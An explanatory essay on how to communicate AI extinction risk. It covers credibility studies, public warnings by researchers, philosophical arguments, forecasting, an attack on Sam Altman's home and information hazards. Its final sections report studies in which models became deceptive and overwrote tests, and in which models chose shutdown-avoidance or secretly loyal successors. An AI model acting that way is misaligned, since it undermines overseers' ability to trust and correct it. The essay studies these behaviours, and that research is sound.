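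Scientists who stay out of politics often do so because they are afraid of losing the public's trust. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this fear was justified in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography and a single Facebook post by an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson, as one of the team explained in The Conversation. The biography described him as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, according to IFLScience. The post had six versions. In the mildest, he reported that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million, and in others he discussed the options, urged people to act, or recommended a particular measure.

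His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* quotes the team's conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude". Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but cautioned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that it was no "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

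Results from one policy and one fictional person are limited evidence. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) used Dr Wilson again, this time as the author of a newspaper article, and varied both his subject and his proposal. Each of 2,453 Americans read an article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers, another added a mild proposal, such as signs about washing hands, and a third added a divisive one, such as compulsory flu vaccination. Readers then rated Dr Wilson on a scale from 1 to 8.

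Calling for compulsory vaccination lowered the scientist's rating by 0.38 points, compared with only describing the dangers of flu. On severe weather, both the mild and the divisive proposal raised his rating, by 0.28 and 0.26. On climate change, the mild proposal raised it by 0.29 and the divisive one made no difference. On marijuana, neither had a clear effect. These changes are small, at most about a quarter of the usual spread in readers' ratings. They suggest that the public objects more to particular remedies than to scientists proposing remedies. Open partisanship probably does more damage to credibility. When other researchers showed Americans invented academic profiles, participants rated the politically neutral ones as most credible, and stronger political posts on either side lowered the ratings.

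Protest goes further than writing an article. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) describes an October 2024 study that gave Americans a news story about a demonstration against offshore oil drilling. The analysis included 2,856 of them. The demonstration was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. The story either left out an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, or said that Fraser had endorsed the protest or taken part in it.

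Fraser's part in the protest made no difference to how much people trusted environmental scientists in general. The data were about 38 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. For trust in Fraser himself, the ratio was less than 2, which is hardly evidence either way, and it compares only the stories in which he endorsed the protest with those in which he joined it. People who read the story without him couldn't rate him, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted him more if he had stayed out of the protest. He also didn't help the protesters much. Dablander and colleagues had expected a scientist's support to turn people against drilling, but they found strong evidence that it didn't.

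All of this concerns the public, but *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a second fear, that colleagues will stop believing in an advocate's objectivity. Experiments on newspaper readers can't show whether that happens. They are also an imperfect guide to AI, because Dr Wilson and Dr Fraser had nothing to sell. Beall and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted scientists with university funding more than those with private funding, and trusted speakers more when they seemed to argue against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before he began to warn about AI, may well get a better hearing than the head of an AI company who says the same thing.

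## The case for warning early and in plain words

Some people who fear AI think the public should hear about the worst case now, in blunt terms. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it, but each has said publicly, without waiting for proof, that AI could kill everyone.

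### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Companies train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well, rather than by writing its aims into it. Nobody can yet tell from the numbers what the model will pursue when it is more capable or in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who had many children but produced humans who invented birth control. A superintelligence whose aims differed from what its makers wanted would have uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and people would be too weak to stop it. Engineers usually learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive the first failure of a system that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect everyone to die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques.

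Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work by treaty. In their book, they propose banning anyone from keeping more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they have put a draft treaty online.

Critics mostly attack the step from training to aims. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply, points out that humans still want children despite birth control, and that today's training methods might well produce systems that go on following instructions even when they are free to do anything. Developers could then direct those systems to prevent a takeover. This is enough to put near-certainty in doubt, though "plausibly fine" is not very reassuring. Another complaint is that the warnings are unfalsifiable. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay that 80,000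 Hours lists among the main critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The complaint is fair for the last step, extinction, but less so for the step from training to aims, which researchers can test.

### Hinton, Coxon and Hubinger

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, Philip Ball writes in Prospect. His estimates of the risk have varied. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. Besides calling for more safety research, he has mainly asked people to take the danger seriously.

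Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI "earnestly believe" everyone could be dead by the end of the decade. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a later system that would improve itself faster than people could supervise it. He urged researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions, and suggested costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

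The celebrity news site TMZ reported in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) that Coxon put the odds at 10 per cent within ten years. According to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, he told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die in the immediate future, and that any slowdown would have to include China.

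Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its aims match what people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one. The Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that this was his personal view, not the company's. He did not ask for any particular policy in the parts of his reply that reporters quoted.

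Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. Coxon also did not reveal a hidden safety failure. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that in four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead there. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still holds shares in OpenAI. His testimony is mainly about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger's reply is good corroboration of that.

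### Why not wait for a clear disaster?

Governments act slowly, particularly when they need rivals to agree. Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and it came into force in 1970. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, governments that wait until the danger is obvious will act too late. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book, that some officials in Washington already share their concerns but can do little until far more officials, there and abroad, join them.

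People who act early have to guess what the danger will look like. A law written in 2014 to control the machine in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would probably have done little to regulate chatbots. But some preparations would help in almost any version of the danger, such as knowing who owns the largest stocks of AI chips or giving a regulator the power to stop a training run. They also cost little, so they pass the test of probability, loss and cost even at low odds. A worldwide halt would cost far more and so needs a stronger argument.

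The usual argument for warning early is that some harms, such as extinction, are permanent, whereas a country can repeal a bad law or rebuild a wrecked power grid. Opponents answer that delaying AI also does permanent harm to anyone who dies of a disease it would have cured. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Even on the absurd assumption that AI would abolish death on the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. With more realistic hopes for medicine, the required reduction is much smaller. The objection therefore succeeds only if a year's delay would make AI hardly any safer, which some opponents of a halt do believe.

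Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, doubts that people who wait can count on a smaller disaster coming first to show them what to do. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the incident felt more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure that another warning shot as clear would come before it was too late, because future groups of agents could hide their activity better and companies could paper over the problem.

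Her example can support the opposite conclusion. The attack was a warning shot, nobody died, and outsiders investigated it. Coxon himself thinks such events make agreements between American laboratories easier to imagine. If incidents worsen gradually, governments may get several chances to learn.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an incident helps only people who understand what caused it. They describe alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the cause. After the Hugging Face attack, some critics of the AI industry dismissed the reports as marketing, which suggests that people can fail to understand even a well-documented incident. This is a good reason to describe the danger beforehand, so that people know what to look for. It is a weaker reason to think that no clear warning will come, and it is inconsistent to treat every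 incident as confirmation while denying that any incident could ever be clear enough.

### Are people entitled to know?

Medical researchers have to tell volunteers about the risks of a trial, even if the risks are small and the drug would probably help. Many people would say the public should be told about the risks of AI too, since billions of the people who bear them own no shares in the companies and never agreed to take part. Coxon made a version of this argument when he wrote that such a gamble should not be launched "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). The Next Web, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took him to mean that private companies should not make this decision alone.

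Investors already have a right to be told about risks. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they publish before selling shares to the public. It would be odd to give investors this right but deny it to everyone else whose lives might be at risk.

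However, a right to know covers only what is known, and critics deny that Hubinger knows how large the risk is. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10 per cent, most people take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has a record of predicting such things. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that no such record exists. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy" about climate change.

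Gold is right about how the number sounds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but sounds to everyone else like the chance of a plane crashing. The typical researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts also said 10 per cent when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI, but this adds little support because those answers were guesses too. Hubinger and Coxon also reported things they were well placed to know. Hubinger said that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them. The public can use such facts whatever it thinks of the 10 per cent. Speakers who give a probability should also explain how they arrived at it.

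Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, someone warned about AI risks can't individually opt out. But they can vote, write to a legislator or decline to work for AI companies, which is perhaps enough to make the information worth having.

### Saying what one believes

Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, and tells a reporter that AI "poses serious challenges". The reporter will probably think of lost jobs or fake videos. The statement is true, but the researcher knows that the reporter has misunderstood it and does not correct the misunderstanding.

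In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares says that listeners pick up a speaker's embarrassment and treat the speaker's fears as shameful. They are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker talks as though it were obvious and serious. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he hoped that public figures would begin to discuss extinction openly, so that nobody would need to do it in "hushed tones" any more.

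Stating a belief accurately is honest, and it is much better advice than acting as though the belief were obvious. Acting that way can mislead listeners, who may take the speaker's confidence as a sign that experts agree, and on AI they do not. A speaker can avoid this by stating his view without embarrassment and mentioning that well-informed colleagues think he is wrong.

Others object that frank talk of extinction might put people off. Audience surveys and the polls taken after Coxon resigned can help test this. Even if it does, honesty still requires a speaker to say what he thinks when asked directly.

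### Hans Jonas on prophecies of doom

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known philosophical defence of listening to such warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. He held that when a new technology might threaten humanity's existence, people should give more heed to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He had several reasons:

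1. Nature changes living things in small steps and can afford many mistakes. Modern technology takes a few enormous steps and can't.
2. A technology gathers momentum once people depend on it, so they are freest to change course at the beginning, when they know least about where it leads.
3. A person may gamble with what is his own, and sometimes with lesser interests of other people. Nobody may stake the existence of humanity, because it belongs to no one and everything else people value depends on it.

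Jonas allowed one exception to the third point. A statesman may risk everything to save his nation from destruction, but not to make it richer or greater. By this standard, the hope of curing disease could never justify risking extinction, however good the odds. But Coxon says that Anthropic's staff defend their part in the race by arguing that no one else would act responsibly. This defence relies on Jonas's exception, and would succeed only if the company's participation made the worst outcome less likely.

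A familiar objection to precaution, made by the American lawyer Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that doing nothing is also dangerous. If someone predicted that an engineered plague would wipe out humanity in a world without advanced AI, Jonas's rule would forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. Jonas's defenders can reply that the rule covers only the loss of everything, and that few people think a ten-year pause would end humanity. This reply works in most cases, but not against someone who does expect the plague.

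A more serious gap is that Jonas doesn't make clear how plausible a prophecy has to be. He thought that where the stakes were ultimate, people should treat a doubtful but possible disaster as certain when deciding what to do. Applying this rule to every disaster that somebody can describe leads back to Pascal's mugging. Jonas gives people a reason to heed a credible warning more than an equally credible promise, but someone still has to show that the warning is credible.

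### Is Jean-Pierre Dupuy's fated catastrophe coherent?

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy went beyond Jonas in 2002 with a book on what he called enlightened doomsaying. He thought people often know a catastrophe is coming and do nothing because they don't believe what they know. As long as they see it as one possibility among others, it never seems quite real. He proposed that they treat it as a fate already fixed in the future, so that they find the will to prevent it.

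Dupuy likes to retell a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warning neighbours who ignore him, dresses in mourning and tells them he is grieving for the people who will die tomorrow, including them. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that his prediction may turn out to be false.

If the flood were certain, the carpenter's work couldn't save the town. He comes because he thinks Noah may yet turn out to be wrong. A neighbour who believed Noah completely would be a fatalist, with no reason to act.

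Dupuy recognises that belief in a coming catastrophe can lead people to prevent it, which would make the prediction false. His answer adapts a model from French economic planning, in which the government announced a target attractive and credible enough for firms to invest as though it were settled, and their investment then brought it about. Since belief in a catastrophe has the opposite effect, Dupuy adds the proviso that people will avert it unless there is an accident. His example is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks works because war could always break out by mistake, so the catastrophe remains part of the future even while everyone avoids it.

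A little arithmetic shows what this does to the idea of fate. Suppose a disaster is 50 per cent likely if nobody expects it. If everyone is sure that it will happen, they work so hard that the probability falls to 10 per cent, and in between it falls in proportion to how strongly they expect it. If people expect it with probability *q*, the real probability is

*p* = 0.5 − 0.4*q*.

If a prophet convinces everyone that disaster is certain, the actual probability becomes 10 per cent, so his forecast is wrong. If he convinces them that it is 10 per cent likely, they relax and the actual probability becomes 46 per cent. A forecast of about 36 per cent is the only one that is still correct after people believe it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that elections also have such a forecast, as long as voters respond smoothly to what they read.

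Therefore, if Dupuy's catastrophe is certain, nobody can avert it, and if it has some chance of not happening, it isn't fated. He would reject the arithmetic, because he doesn't think the remaining chance of an accident is an ordinary probability, but he still needs the accident to be less than certain. His proposal makes more sense as an exercise of the imagination, like setting a watch ten minutes fast to avoid missing trains, which can work until the owner starts to subtract the ten minutes.

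Dupuy's device also conflicts with the demand for plain words. In the example, the announcement that most reduces the danger is false, and someone who thinks soft language misreports a speaker's beliefs can't consistently recommend exaggeration. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the device, because their forecast is conditional and could still be true if people took the advice and never built a superintelligence.

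### Near-certainty or a range, a halt or preparation

Hubinger's estimate puts the chance of survival above half, as did Hinton's, at least when he took other people's opinions into account. Yudkowsky and Soares think such figures understate a danger that follows almost inevitably from how companies build AI. They can also point out that many people who hear "10 per cent" will feel that a 90 per cent chance of survival is pretty safe.

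An argument with several steps makes near-certainty hard to justify. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of five independent steps should be only 59 per cent sure of the conclusion. To be 95 per cent sure, they would need to be 99 per cent sure of every step. Soares has replied that survival is what needs many things to go right, and that any one failure could be fatal. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is over whether AI systems are safe unless something goes wrong or dangerous unless somebody solves the problem, and the answer determines which calculation applies.

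Their estimates only partly explain what they ask for. If nobody can align a superintelligence on the first attempt, better tests and emergency plans won't save anyone, and a halt is the only useful request. Someone who thinks researchers might succeed has reason to give them more money, computing power and time. But Coxon, whose reported figure is about the same as Hubinger's, suggested a temporary ban. In the same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Christiano said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but he evidently thinks he can do some good from inside a company.

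In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a letter that took a middle position. According to Nolan, it called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. People who want a halt would need such tools to enforce it, and people who only want to prepare could support building them without agreeing on when to use them.

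## The case for restraint in how dangers are described

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously wish that Coxon, Hubinger and Yudkowsky would describe those dangers differently. They agree that companies and researchers should disclose what they know, but they dislike dramatic language and probabilities that sound more exact than they are. Some also think that a warning can do harm, and occasionally help to bring about the thing it describes.

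### The evidence dilemma

The best-known example of restrained writing about AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

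In the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave them unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

When the experts restated the dilemma in February 2026, they described the danger of acting too early as "entrenching ineffective interventions", in wording that the blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces. The change is small but significant, because an entrenched measure stays in place instead of wasting effort only for a while. A country can always repeal a bad law, as people who want early warnings argue, but it may not do so soon. Many airports still enforce the limit on liquids in hand luggage that governments introduced as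 an emergency measure in 2006.

The first edition also described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears, so they can act faster when it does. Governments can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release instead of endangering the public.

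The experts also express uncertainty carefully, separating risks that already cause documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. The 2025 edition gave no probability for loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the experts think AI progress could slow down for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

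The statement that AI progress may slow down, continue or speed up covers every possibility, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Nobody could fairly call it alarmist, but a minister who wants to do nothing can find as much support in it as one who wants a ban.

### Are the probabilities good enough to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more to the numbers used to describe AI risk than to the words. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". When a hunch that nobody would base a law on is expressed as "10 per cent", officials start to treat it as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. But governments have to choose which risks to worry about, and the fact that nobody can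 rule out an alien invasion doesn't make them worry much about one.

The argument that nobody has shown good judgement about this sort of event is stronger than it first looks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of many unrelated disasters, exaggerating tenfold because the true chance of each is 0.1 per cent. After a hundred such forecasts, probably none of the disasters will have happened, but there would be more than a one-in-three chance of the same result if he were right. It would take about 300 forecasts without a single disaster to give strong evidence that 1 per cent was too high, and nobody has made that many comparable forecasts about the end of the world.

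Good forecasting records on ordinary questions don't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 per cent by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups' estimates barely changed after months of discussion. The difference matters for policy because a costly law could easily be worthwhile if the risk is 3 per cent but wasteful if it is 0.38 per cent.

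Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of existential risk and would do some good even if that risk were negligible. They think restrictions on AI development fail this test and would probably increase the risk. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where they published the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

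A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in a longer reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stated probabilities, unlike vague language, let other people check who has been right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and plans. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker one of forecasts about extinction, because nobody can check those for accuracy.

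Applying Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed rule to every policy also amounts to guessing that the probability of an existential disaster is zero. If a policy is worth having even when that risk is negligible, a government should adopt it without ever having heard of the risk. The rule still allows quite a lot, since better computer security and outside testing of new models would help against ordinary crime. But officials considering something more expensive have to ask how likely the disaster is. They would do better to ask for a range of estimates, and the reasons behind each, than for one person's number.

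### Can warnings lead to violence?

An accurate warning can still do harm. Some people may despair, and others may stop listening if the danger never appears. Since April 2026, critics have worried most about violence.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, a man threw a lit firebomb at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco at 3.37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. the man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene and a document in three parts. One part discussed "our impending extinction", and another listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The writer said that if he was going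 to call on others to kill, he had to lead by example.

San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty in May. The Associated Press (2026) reported that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis. His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently, according to WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home set to appear* (2026).

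In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Ward's hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis would allow him to seek treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not asking for that (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet tested either side's account.

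There is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction from AI. He had posted in an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In one message he wrote that it was "time to actually act", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. KRDO reported that he also talked to the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. It is much less clear what turned the fear into an attack. Psychosis and a fear of AI could both have played a part, because delusions often take their content from whatever people are talking about.

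In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the attack on Sam Altman's residence the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and described the suspect as a PauseAI member. PauseAI denied that he was a member. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group said that he had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages.

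*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes a more careful version of Tan's argument. Abrams argues that people who think the world is about to end will tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams compares them with followers of Islamic State and with Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people to bring down modern technology. Another example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

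But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans agreed that they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. The belief may make violence easier for a few people already close to it, but can't explain much by itself. People can also turn to violence over AI without holding that belief. Days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

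The campaigners condemned the attack on Altman at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both PauseAI and Stop AI, a more radical group, denied that the suspect had ever been a member. The previous November, a person associated with Stop AI had disappeared after an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff. Stop AI warned the security departments of the large AI companies, according to statements collected in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

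Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics have quoted this against him since. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguished the force that backs a law from other violence. One commenter on the essay was unconvinced by the practical case against violence and doubted the research showing that violent movements lose support, saying that nobody wants to publish a paper finding that violent protest works.

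The risk of violence is real, though the known cases are few and have mixed causes. Anyone who warns of extinction therefore has good reason to reject violence explicitly and to tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. It is doubtful that softer wording would have stopped Moreno-Gama, since he spent time in places where people discuss the arguments in detail. Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" (SFist, *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman*, 2026). He asked for calmer rhetoric but also called the fear of AI justified.

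### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Being accurate therefore doesn't remove the risk. One type he listed is the attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing out which of them matter.

The clearest case involves al-Qaeda. In 2001 an American reporter in Kabul bought a computer that the group's leaders had used. It contained a 1999 memo about biological and chemical weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. He wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The group started a weapons programme, though it is not known to have used any of the resulting weapons in an attack.

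In an earlier case that ended much worse, the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii reportedly reasoned that if the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned biological weapons, they must be effective. He built up Japan's biological weapons programme, and his units killed thousands of people.

Some AI warnings carry the same risk. When a company announces that its new model might help a beginner make a biological weapon, most people see a reason for safeguards, but the announcement may also encourage a would-be attacker to try the model. Warnings about loss of control are much less useful to attackers. In April 2023 an anonymous user did instruct an AI agent built on OpenAI's technology to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter.

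Computer security researchers have a workable compromise for this kind of problem. They report a flaw privately to the company responsible, typically allow about 90 days for a fix, and then publish. People who warn about AI can similarly tell the public how bad a harm could be and give the method only to those who can guard against it. Judging by al-Zawahiri's memo, they should also avoid stressing how easy an attack would be, since that was what caught his attention. The hazard is a strong reason not to publish methods, but a fairly weak reason not to tell the public that a danger exists.

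### Did warnings start the race?

A warning that AI could overpower every army may tempt some listeners to build it, even as it frightens others. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build one. The United States went on to build one, but Germany had given up serious work on a bomb by 1942. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, although a British report of 1941 probably did more to get the American project going.

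The history of the AI companies fits this pattern well. In 2010 two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through a conference organised by the institute now called MIRI, and he became one of their first large investors. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Several of OpenAI's staff later left, partly out of concern about safety, and founded Anthropic. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a critic, but these events partly support his claim.

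Silence would not necessarily have been safer. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and investors learned more about the technology's value from ChatGPT's success, beginning in late 2022, than from any warning. Warnings probably sped up AI development most when hardly anyone believed that machines could match people. By 2026 every large government and investor had heard that claim, so repeating it does little to speed development further.

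Whether a warning encourages people to race to build AI depends largely on what it implies about the winner. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which gives everybody a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the winner will die along with everyone else, which removes that reason for anyone who believes them. Someone who hears only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may discount the danger but still believe the claim about its power.

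A model that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013 gives a reason to leave rivals' progress out of warnings, too. In it, several teams race to build AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Teams that know how far ahead or behind they are can take more risks than teams that know nothing about their position. If that holds outside the model, a warning that a rival is two months from superintelligence is more likely to speed up a race than a warning about the dangers of the technology in general.

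### Do stories about hostile AI make models behave worse?

Warnings about AI, unlike warnings about other technologies, may affect how the technology behaves. AI companies train language models on text from the internet, including novels about murderous computers and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained to continue such text might, if told that it is an AI assistant, behave the way AI systems usually do in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

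Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in January 2025. They further trained a version of Claude, the company's model, on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set stated that Claude often cheats to score well on its tests, and the second stated that it never does. Neither included worked examples of cheating. The model trained on the first set became more flattering and more deceptive in its reasoning, and occasionally overwrote the tests in programming tasks. Standard later training removed the worst of this behaviour, though traces could remain.

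In May of that year, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally run a version of the experiment. An early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up details from transcripts of a model pretending to obey. Researchers had published the transcripts as part of a safety study.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment on how text about AI affects models trained from scratch. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, per model. They gave the first model ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories of evil machines such as HAL 9000. They gave the third and fourth ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for the third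 model) or well (for the fourth).

They then put 4,174 questions to the models. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, and the bad one always had some benefit for the model, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

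| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for restraint, since removing talk about AI clearly improved the answers. But the filter took out films, novels, news and research together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. Adding stories about AI behaving badly made only a small difference, and none on the textbook questions. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent are close to chance.

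The effect of the bad stories reversed after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The model trained on more of them then chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But the harm lasted when they added the bad stories only towards the end of the main training.

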